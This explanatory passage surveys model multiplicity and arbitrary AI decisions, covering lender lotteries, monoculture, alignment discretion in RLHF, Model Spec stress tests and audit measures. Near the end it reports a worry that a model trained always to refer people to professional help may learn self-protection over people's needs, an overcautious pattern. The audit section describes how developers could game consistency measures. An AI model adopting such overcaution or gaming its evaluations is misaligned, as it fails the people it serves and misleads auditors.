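| Prediction task | Pairwise reconciliation: disagreement | Pairwise reconciliation: accuracy | Local patching: disagreement | Local patching: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | −99.7% | +0.3% | −40.0% | −0.5% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | −99.8% | −0.7% | −18.9% | −1.8% |
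| Moving house | −90.5% | +1.0% | −20.8% | −0.8% |
| Long commute | −96.1% | +2.6% | −21.9% | −4.2% |

Pairwise reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. But it partly pulls the models towards their average, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. It cannot fix a mistake that all 25 models share, which is why Haghighat and colleagues combine it with local patching. The study measured disagreement only within each edited set, so it did not test whether a developer who started with a different pool of models would have reached the same decisions.

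Haghighat and colleagues suspect that local patching lost accuracy because they used only five neighbours. The formula may also be a cause. Suppose a model gives five similar borrowers a 50% chance of repaying, and four of them repay. The method averages only the errors in the majority direction, so it raises the prediction for a similar applicant from 50% to 100%, although 80% would fit the neighbours better. The change passes the safety check because the average squared error still falls, from 0.25 to 0.20.

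Outlier correction carries a different risk. If the records show that a borrower repaid when she was expected to default, the records may be wrong, but she may also be the kind of person the models misjudge. In that case, changing her outcome to "default" would remove evidence of the models' error.

### Choosing a model on purpose

A lender may prefer to use a single model and explain why it chose that one. Black and colleagues, in *Model Multiplicity*, propose that developers write down a *meta-rule*, a list of every requirement a model must meet, with a reason for each. Their example for lending requires more than 95% accuracy, features drawn only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal rates of correct approval across groups. The developer should also record how much time, money and data it had, so that an auditor can judge whether it searched hard enough.

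The meta-rule should state the result the developer wants. If the aim is a smaller racial gap, the meta-rule should limit the gap itself, because removing a feature that seems responsible may not reduce the gap.

Several models will usually satisfy the rule, as Marx and colleagues found when they added a fairness criterion on COMPAS. Black and colleagues describe three ways to proceed:

- A majority vote suits a central authority such as a government agency, which has a special duty to be consistent.
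- Drawing a new model at random for each decision suits frequent, low-stakes choices. If 70% of good models predict that a user prefers credit card adverts and 30% car adverts, she sees a mix of both.
- Drawing one model at random and using it for everybody suits lenders and employers, provided each makes its own draw.

None of these needs to reduce accuracy further than the meta-rule itself does, since every model in the draw is acceptable. They make the selection deliberate, but that may not satisfy a rejected applicant. The lender can now explain why it used a random draw, but it still can't give her a reason why the draw went against her.

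### Partial lotteries

When many employers use the same ranking, an applicant just below the cutoff can be rejected by all of them. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose giving some places to the strongest candidates and filling the rest by lottery among people near the cutoff. An employer with 100 interviews to offer might give 50 to the top 50 applicants and hold a lottery for the other 50 among the next 100. Higher-ranked people in the lottery would have a somewhat better chance.

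Suppose three employers share a ranking, and each has three interviews left for the same ten borderline applicants. Without a lottery, the top three of the ten get an interview with every employer and the other seven get none. If each employer instead draws three names at random, every applicant has a 0.3 chance with each. The chance of three rejections is then:

(1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 0.34

With the lottery, the chance of getting no interview falls from 1 to 0.34 for the seven lower-ranked applicants and rises from 0 to 0.34 for the three just above the cutoff. On average, about 3.4 of the ten get no interview, instead of seven, though the lottery does not create jobs. The employers have to draw separately, because if they all used a single draw from their shared vendor, seven people would again get no interview.

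In simulations by Jain and colleagues, each decider selected a quarter of the applicants. When deciders filled half their places by lottery among people near the cutoff, the expected share of suitable people among those selected fell by about 2%. With more than two deciders, randomizing enough to cause a loss of that size could reduce the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20%. The loss grew disproportionately as deciders randomized more, and it was larger when places were scarcer.

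Jain and colleagues also tested a lottery based on disagreement between models, using Swiss records of about 78,000 unemployed people. The aim was to give scarce help to those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 models on different samples and gave places to everyone whom all 11 selected. They filled the remaining places by lottery, with better chances for people selected by more of the models. The last three columns show how many of the people selected stayed unemployed for at least a year.

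| Model type | Places filled by lottery | No lottery | Lottery based on disagreement | Lottery near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

The lottery based on disagreement reduced performance less for every type of model. Even with random forests, where it filled almost a third of the places, the loss was only 0.2 percentage points. Multiplicity would lead one to expect this, since the models had little basis for choosing between the people in the draw. Such lotteries also make use of the many equally useful selections that Jain, Wang and colleagues found in hospital data.

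A lottery is appropriate only when people compete for something scarce. Jain and colleagues rule it out in criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant on the facts of the case, not against other defendants. The lottery is also only partial, because a draw between a patient with a 99% chance of surviving a transplant and one with a 1% chance would be hard to defend, even for someone who accepts Broome's view that weaker claims deserve some chance. Jain and colleagues don't accept ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, since reviewers' biases can concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

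### Training models that fail separately

A vendor with one dataset and several clients could try to train models that rarely all make the same mistake. *Monoculture Robust Learning* studies theoretically, without experiments, how far this is possible.

The simplest method is to train each client's model on its own separate sample. If a model trained this way is wrong about an applicant with probability q, then k models are all wrong about her with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.1 and three clients, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, compared with 10% if they share one model. But the vendor needs three times as much data to keep each model as accurate as before. If it splits its existing data instead, each model has less training data and will usually be less accurate. The paper cites a proof that splitting can still reduce joint failures, but the proof only covers cases where some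 rule in the model class is always right, which is unrealistic for lending or hiring.

The vendor could also train each model on the same data with a different random seed. This helps if a mistake depends on the seed, but not if it comes from the data. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up 1% of the population. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. Such a sample contains no evidence about the group, so every model trained on it may reject the whole group, and training more models would not help. With a sample of 500 people, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%.

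The paper's main result concerns algorithms that are *pointwise replicable*, which means that with the same seed they usually make the same prediction about a person even if the training sample changes. Such stability might seem to make monoculture worse. But if changing the sample hardly matters, a mistake about someone must usually come from the seed, and a new seed gives her a new chance. If the prediction changes with probability at most ρ when the sample changes, and q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples:

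P(all k models are wrong about her) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three models, the limit is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. This is better than using one shared model but worse than using separate samples. Replicability also requires a lot of data, with the amount growing roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² or faster. The paper therefore recommends separate samples unless the vendor needs replicability for another reason or has a huge number of clients.

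### Why stable decisions can make deciders more alike

Suppose an applicant applies to ten lenders, and 60% of good models would reject them. Each lender could draw one good model at random or follow the majority vote of a very large number of good models.

| Each lender uses | Chance that two lenders agree about her | Chance that all ten reject her |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly drawn model | 52% | 0.6% |
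| A large majority vote | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Voting makes each lender's decision much less dependent on chance, but if 60% of the models would reject an applicant, every lender that uses the vote rejects her. Black and colleagues warn that lenders who all use the same majority vote effectively create a monoculture. Reconciling models can have the same effect, and a pooled ranking goes further because all firms use one average. Separate random draws protect an applicant from being rejected everywhere, but each lender's decision then depends on chance.

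Whether arbitrariness or repeated rejection matters more depends on how many deciders there are and whether they are allocating something scarce. A benefits office applying a legal standard is the only decider, and it should treat the same case the same way each time. It can use a vote among models or Reconcile, and refer close cases to staff. Employers choosing among the same applicants have more reason to use separate models or lotteries. A hospital should not make diagnoses by lottery, but its patients still benefit if a second hospital uses a different model.

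Firms can also treat clear and unclear cases differently, as in the Swiss test. Each firm follows the models when nearly all of them agree and holds its own lottery when they are split. The applicant in the table would then have about a 40% chance with each lender, while people on whom the models agree would get stable decisions.

This does not help people whom every model confidently misjudges. Jain and colleagues found such people in the Swiss data and tested a separate lottery for people with unusual records, who made up a fifth of the population. They took the places that this group would have won on their scores, between 1% and 3% of the total, and allocated them at random within the group. The share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year fell by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Each person in the lottery had only about a 1–4% chance of a place, so better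 data about them would probably help more.

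## Non-arbitrariness as a target for alignment, and how to measure it

A majority vote among models can make each lender's decisions more stable and still leave every lender rejecting the same person. Developers who want to avoid arbitrary decisions therefore have to choose a target, as do researchers who work on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with people's intentions and with social, legal and ethical principles. There is no agreed target in the literature. Researchers who study multiplicity mostly measure whether equally good models agree. Others measure whether a model follows its written principles, or count the people whom every decision-maker rejects.

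### Three possible targets

A developer could adopt any of these as a target:

- *Stability:* equally good models and equivalent prompts would give the person the same decision.
- *Stated reasons:* the decision follows from reasons that the decision-maker gave in advance.
- *No added rejection:* using the model does not increase the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects.

A system can meet some of these targets and fail another:

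| System | Stability | Stated reasons | No added rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces | Yes | No | Yes, if other employers ignore shoelaces |
| Each employer holds its own lottery among equally qualified applicants | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ten lenders share one accurate model with published criteria | Yes | Yes | No |

Sharing one model can do an applicant extra harm even when every equally good model the vendor could build would reject her. Suppose ten lenders all use a model that the vendor trained on credit files, and the applicant is a recent immigrant whose file is empty. Every good model built from credit files rejects her, so the decision is stable, and it follows from the published criteria. A lender with its own model that looked at rent payments might have accepted her. Stability is always relative to a set of models, and the set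 that a vendor can build from its own data may be much narrower than the set that independent lenders would build from theirs.

If the target is only that decisions follow from stated reasons, an employer can meet it by publishing a preference for applicants with purple shoelaces and applying it to every decision. Someone still has to judge whether the reason is a good one, because no measure of consistency can do that.

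### How developers' choices bear on the targets

Ganesh and colleagues divide developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones, and whether a system meets these targets depends partly on which of its developer's choices fall into each group. Developers can give reasons for intentional choices, such as picking a simple model so that people can follow its reasoning. Arbitrary choices threaten stability, and Ganesh said in an interview for AIhub's *Studying multiplicity* (2026) that they leave little justification for why an individual receives a certain prediction. Conventional choices threaten the target of no added rejection, because developers who copy one another build similar models.

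Most real choices are a mixture. A chatbot developer might intentionally train on a public collection of human judgments to make her chatbot less harmful, but follow convention by picking the most popular collection without comparing it with others. Knowing a choice's effect isn't enough to make it intentional. Ganesh and colleagues don't count using a pretrained model as intentional when no other is available, even if the developer knows what it will do.

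The division also doesn't match the targets exactly. If every developer adopts the same carefully reasoned rule, the rule is intentional but can still exclude the same people everywhere.

Language models make conventional choices more important. *From Decisions to Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2026) notes that many developers now write prompts for a pretrained model instead of training their own, which raises the risk of homogenization when everyone relies on a few providers. It also lists new places where equally good options can diverge, including prompts, reward models and the human preferences behind them.

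### When principles leave the choice open

Stated reasons are hard to apply when principles don't settle a case. This happens constantly in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train chatbots. Annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Annotators often get little guidance on what "better" means. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting latitude *alignment discretion* and compares it to the discretion of judges.

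They start by checking which of the two answers fits each principle better. There are three possible results:

- *Consensus:* at least one principle favours one answer, and no principle favours the other.
- *Conflict:* some principles favour one answer and some the other. "Take an aspirin" may fit "be helpful" better, while "See a doctor" fits "refer to experts".
- *Indifference:* no principle favours either answer.

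Under consensus, the principles determine the choice, so Buyl and colleagues count any other choice as arbitrary. Under conflict or indifference, the annotator has to use discretion. When principles conflict, her choice at least shows which one she puts first, but under indifference no stated principle can explain her choice.

For an annotator a, who may be a person or a model, let Pref_a be 1 if a prefers the first answer, −1 if a prefers the second, and 0 if a has no preference. Pref_c has the same values according to which answer fits principle c better. *Discretion arbitrariness* is then:

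DA(a) = P( Pref_a × Pref_c = −1 for some c | consensus and Pref_a ≠ 0 )

For conflicts, *principle supremacy* is how often the annotator sides with principle c when it conflicts with principle c′:

PS(c over c′) = P( Pref_a × Pref_c = 1 | Pref_c × Pref_c′ = −1 and Pref_a ≠ 0 )

Suppose a model judges ten pairs of answers. The principles reach consensus on six pairs, conflict on three and are indifferent on one. If the model goes against the consensus once, its discretion arbitrariness is 1/6, or about 17%, because only the six consensus pairs count. If all three conflicts are between "avoid harm" and "be helpful" and the model sides with "avoid harm" in two of them, the supremacy of "avoid harm" is 2/3.

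Buyl and colleagues then turn these pairwise results into a single ranking, much as chess ratings do. Each principle gets a weight w, chosen so that the annotator's probability of siding with c over c′ is as close as possible to:

1 / (1 + exp(−(w_c − w_c′)))

A supremacy of 2/3 corresponds to a gap of about 0.69 between the two weights. To compare two annotators, Buyl and colleagues calculate the share of principle pairs that the annotators rank in opposite orders. They call this share *discretion discrepancy*, which is unrelated to the discrepancy between models in a Rashomon set. If two annotators rank three principles and disagree on the order of one pair, their discretion discrepancy is 1/3. Two random rankings would differ on half of all pairs on average.

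### What annotators and models did with their discretion

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public collections of human judgments about chatbot answers. They used 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers used 21 statements from the Collective Constitutional AI project, such as "avoid racism and sexism" and "be obedient". They had GPT-4o pick which answer fitted each principle better, with the option of choosing neither. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs.

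| Annotator | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Ranking differs from humans, HH | Ranking differs from humans, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward models trained on each dataset | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B, trained with a reward model | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B, trained with a reward model | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
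| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o's low arbitrariness means little, because the same model decided what the consensus was. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this.

The human figures are also weaker evidence of arbitrariness than they look. The annotators never saw the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was harmful. The definition of consensus is loose, since it's enough for one principle to favor an answer if the other 20 favor neither. An annotator who preferred a less obedient answer for a good reason that wasn't on the list would count as arbitrary. Some of the 28.9% may come from GPT-4o's mistakes about which answer fitted a principle.

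Excluding pairs on which the annotator has no preference can distort the comparison. If the published margins of error are standard errors, the HH figures are based on about 1,200 consensus pairs for the human annotators, about 230 for the trained Mistral-7B and about 55 for the trained Llama-3. The two models apparently stated no preference on most pairs, so their scores cover only a small selection of cases.

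The reward models learned the human pattern fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not. Llama-3's arbitrariness on HH barely changed, from 66.1% before training to 67.3% after. Buyl and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not be enough to transfer human discretion to a language model. Their test could also have missed a change, because they asked the model which of two existing answers it preferred, while training affects what it writes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between language models' stated and revealed preferences.

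Buyl and colleagues also conclude that the commercial models reflect human discretion poorly. This is fair for HH but too strong for PKU, where annotators judged overall quality, helpfulness and safety separately. The ranking of principles behind people's helpfulness judgments differed from the ranking behind their overall quality judgments on 25.6% of principle pairs. The rankings for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from the human ranking for overall quality by no more than that.

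DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o come from three different companies but generally ranked the principles similarly, with support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. If their successors also share priorities, switching providers may not change how conflicts between principles are resolved. Shared datasets could make models even more alike. By the time of the study, developers had used HH to train more than 240 models, so its annotators' unexplained choices may have spread widely.

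### Written principles as a source of reasons

Developers increasingly write down how their models should behave. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method, a language model uses a list of principles to criticize and rank answers, and those rankings help train the final model. But a principle can leave most of the decision open. When the method's developers experimented with the principle of doing what is good for humanity, they acknowledged that it "simply leaves the interpretation" to the AI system, and that the interpretation will be bound to a culture, a language and an era (quoted in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, 2026).

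Which principle applies can also depend on chance. According to Anthropic, as quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the model drew one principle each time it revised or ranked an answer. When two principles conflicted, the draw could determine which answer was rewarded in training. The principles were chosen deliberately, but their application to a particular case was partly arbitrary.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases that written principles fail to settle. The researchers had language models write more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered each request, and Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly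 each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. If one model scores 5 and another 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, the threshold they used for high disagreement.

They then tested whether five OpenAI models followed the company's published *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. Three models from different companies judged each answer by majority vote.

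| Requests | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

More disagreement makes it more likely that at least one of the five answers fails, but it doesn't by itself explain why all five would fail. Zhang and colleagues take the higher rate of shared failure as a sign of problems in the document, and found principles that directly contradicted each other. However, they counted "ambiguous" verdicts as failures, so vague wording raises the failure rate even if every model behaves sensibly. Requests that divide the models may also just be harder to answer well.

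The judges disagreed about what the document required. Each pair gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time. Their kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

In other cases, the models answered very differently and the judges accepted every answer. All the answers met the target of stated reasons, but the answer a user got depended on which model she happened to use.

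OpenAI has since published its own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It used 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, each with a short note on what compliance means in that case. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, was also the grader. If it misinterprets a clause when answering, it may make the same mistake when grading, although the researchers reduced this risk by checking the notes against answers that people had labelled. The prompts were mostly simple everyday requests, so the results provide little evidence about the conflicts that Zhang and colleagues studied.

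Several remedies come from law. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes revising ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement about their meaning, and giving models instructions on how to interpret rules, like those that guide judges. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends adding human decisions on example cases from varied cultures. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI already uses examples near difficult boundaries and lists of considerations for grey areas. These methods can make models more consistent, but a rule can still be bad or arbitrary even if everyone agrees on what it means.

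### Many copies making the same mistake

A judge's mistake affects one case at first, and higher courts have time to correct it before others follow it. Buyl and colleagues point out that a model can repeat one reading of a principle across millions of conversations at once. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, addresses part of this problem. It warns that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations". It gives this as one reason for Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining a task rather than taking drastic action on its own, for example when it finds apparent evidence of fraud.

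Such caution limits the damage from a mistaken intervention, but if caution is wrong in some kind of case, most copies will still make the same mistake. Askell and colleagues presumably accept this because people can usually recover more easily from an ignored warning than from a drastic mistake.

They also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". This helps when a request is harmless from most people and dangerous from a few. In systemic rejection, many employers instead send different messages about the same applicant. A model that screens her CV for one employer usually can't see what the others decided, so even if it followed its principles perfectly, it could not tell from one conversation whether it was adding to her exclusion.

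The constitution also mentions a "homogenization of views", but the concern there is that Claude might make people think alike. OpenAI's account of the Model Spec treats consistency mainly as a benefit, because specific policies reduce variation across similar prompts and make behaviour easier to understand. This consistency helps stability, but whether it also leads every customer's system to reject the same people depends on how many customers use the model for the same kind of decision. A provider or regulator could monitor that number, which can't be learned from a single conversation.

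### An audit with one measure for each target

An auditor could adapt existing measures to test all three targets:

| | Stability | Stated reasons | No added rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Self-consistency across good models and equivalent prompts | Discretion arbitrariness, plus the share of consensus cases with no stated preference | Share of people rejected everywhere, with the model and with a substitute |
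| Baseline | Agreement expected from the approval rate alone | Human reviewers applying the same principles | An equally accurate model built independently from other data |
| Data needed | Retrained models, reworded prompts and real cases | Principles fixed in advance, outside judges and human-labelled cases | Each person's results, linked across decision-makers |
| How to game it | Test only near-identical models | Add principles that turn consensus into conflict | Accept people on paper who will never get a place |

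Self-consistency, the probability that two models agree about a person, needs a baseline because a model that rejects almost everyone will look stable. If two models each approve 5% of applicants and their decisions are unrelated, they still agree about 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, of them. An average self-consistency of 95% is therefore less than halfway from that baseline to perfect agreement. The auditor should also report how many people have low self-consistency, since the average doesn't show this.

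The developer could make its model look less arbitrary by changing only the random seed between versions, or by testing prompts that barely differ. The auditor should therefore decide in advance which data, settings and wordings to vary. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a dissertation on arbitrariness in machine learning, describes how the choice of training settings can lead researchers to inconsistent conclusions about how well algorithms perform. An auditor who picks the settings after seeing the results could reach almost any conclusion. Retraining the largest language models may be too expensive, in which case the audit would have to rely on prompts and on the versions the developer already has.

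The auditor could apply discretion arbitrariness to lending by comparing pairs of applicants. Suppose the lender's stated principles favour lower debts and a longer record of repayment. If the first applicant is better on one principle and no worse on the other, but the lender accepts only the second applicant, the decision goes against a consensus among the principles.

This measure is easy to manipulate. In the ten-case example, the model could state no preference on the pair where it would have gone against the consensus, and its score would fall from 1/6 to 0/5. The developer could get the same score without changing the model by adding a principle that favours the model's choice on that pair, which would turn the consensus into a conflict. The principles therefore have to be fixed before the test, and the auditor has to report how often the model stated no preference. Outside judges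 are also necessary, and they should first show that they agree with one another. If judges disagree on 30% of verdicts, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, an arbitrariness rate of 10% could easily come from disagreement among the judges.

To illustrate added rejection, suppose two lenders reject the same 200 of 1,000 applicants, and a third lender is choosing a model. The lender's preferred model would reject 400 people, including 160 of those 200. An equally accurate model trained on different records would also reject 400, but only 120 of the 200. The preferred model would leave 16% of applicants with no loan and the substitute 12%, so the added rejection is 4 percentage points, or 40 people.

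Under a baseline of independence, the expected figure is 40% of the 200, or 8% of all applicants. This puts the added rejection at 8 points, but those points include applicants who really are poor risks. Comparing the model with a substitute removes much of this problem if the substitute doesn't share the first model's flaws. The choice of substitute, like the choice of any null model, depends on the auditor's judgment about which overlap is acceptable.

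The main obstacle is getting data that link each person's results across employers. A vendor can link results across its own clients, as pymetrics did, but nobody outside government could easily link them across competing vendors. Even with linked data, an employer could meet the target by passing more applicants to recruiters who never read their files. The auditor would therefore need to follow applicants through to interviews and offers, where a fixed number of jobs may mean that helping one applicant hurts another.

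### The case against making non-arbitrariness a goal

Non-arbitrariness can't replace good aims and accurate judgment. A lender could meet all three targets with an unjust rule, such as refusing all women. If it announces the rule and applies it every time, its decisions are stable and follow from stated reasons, and if every other lender accepts women, it adds nobody to the group rejected everywhere. An AI system with harmful aims could likewise pursue them consistently and explain them clearly.

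Aiming directly at stability could do harm. The language model that always chose tetracycline for a pregnant woman was stable on that question but wrong. Rewarding stability too strongly may also make a model less likely to change a decision when better evidence about a patient should change it.

Discretion also has value. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, although they accept that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. Buyl and colleagues regard discretion as necessary in any system of rules, and want developers to document and constrain it while leaving room for different human values.

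Creel and Hellman argue that one arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody, which adds to the doubt. If they are right, a private lender with many competitors has no duty to meet the targets of stability or stated reasons for their own sake. Their view better supports the target of no added rejection. But a lender could meet even that target by approving people who are likely to default, so it can conflict with accuracy.

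These objections apply to maximizing any of the three measures, but much less to using them to find problems. Zhang and colleagues used disagreement between models to find contradictory principles, which a developer can then rewrite. A lender can use low self-consistency to identify applications that need more information, and a regulator can use a high rate of added rejection to decide where to look for a shared flaw. In each case someone still has to decide what the right outcome is, and a system can score well on all three measures while producing the wrong one.
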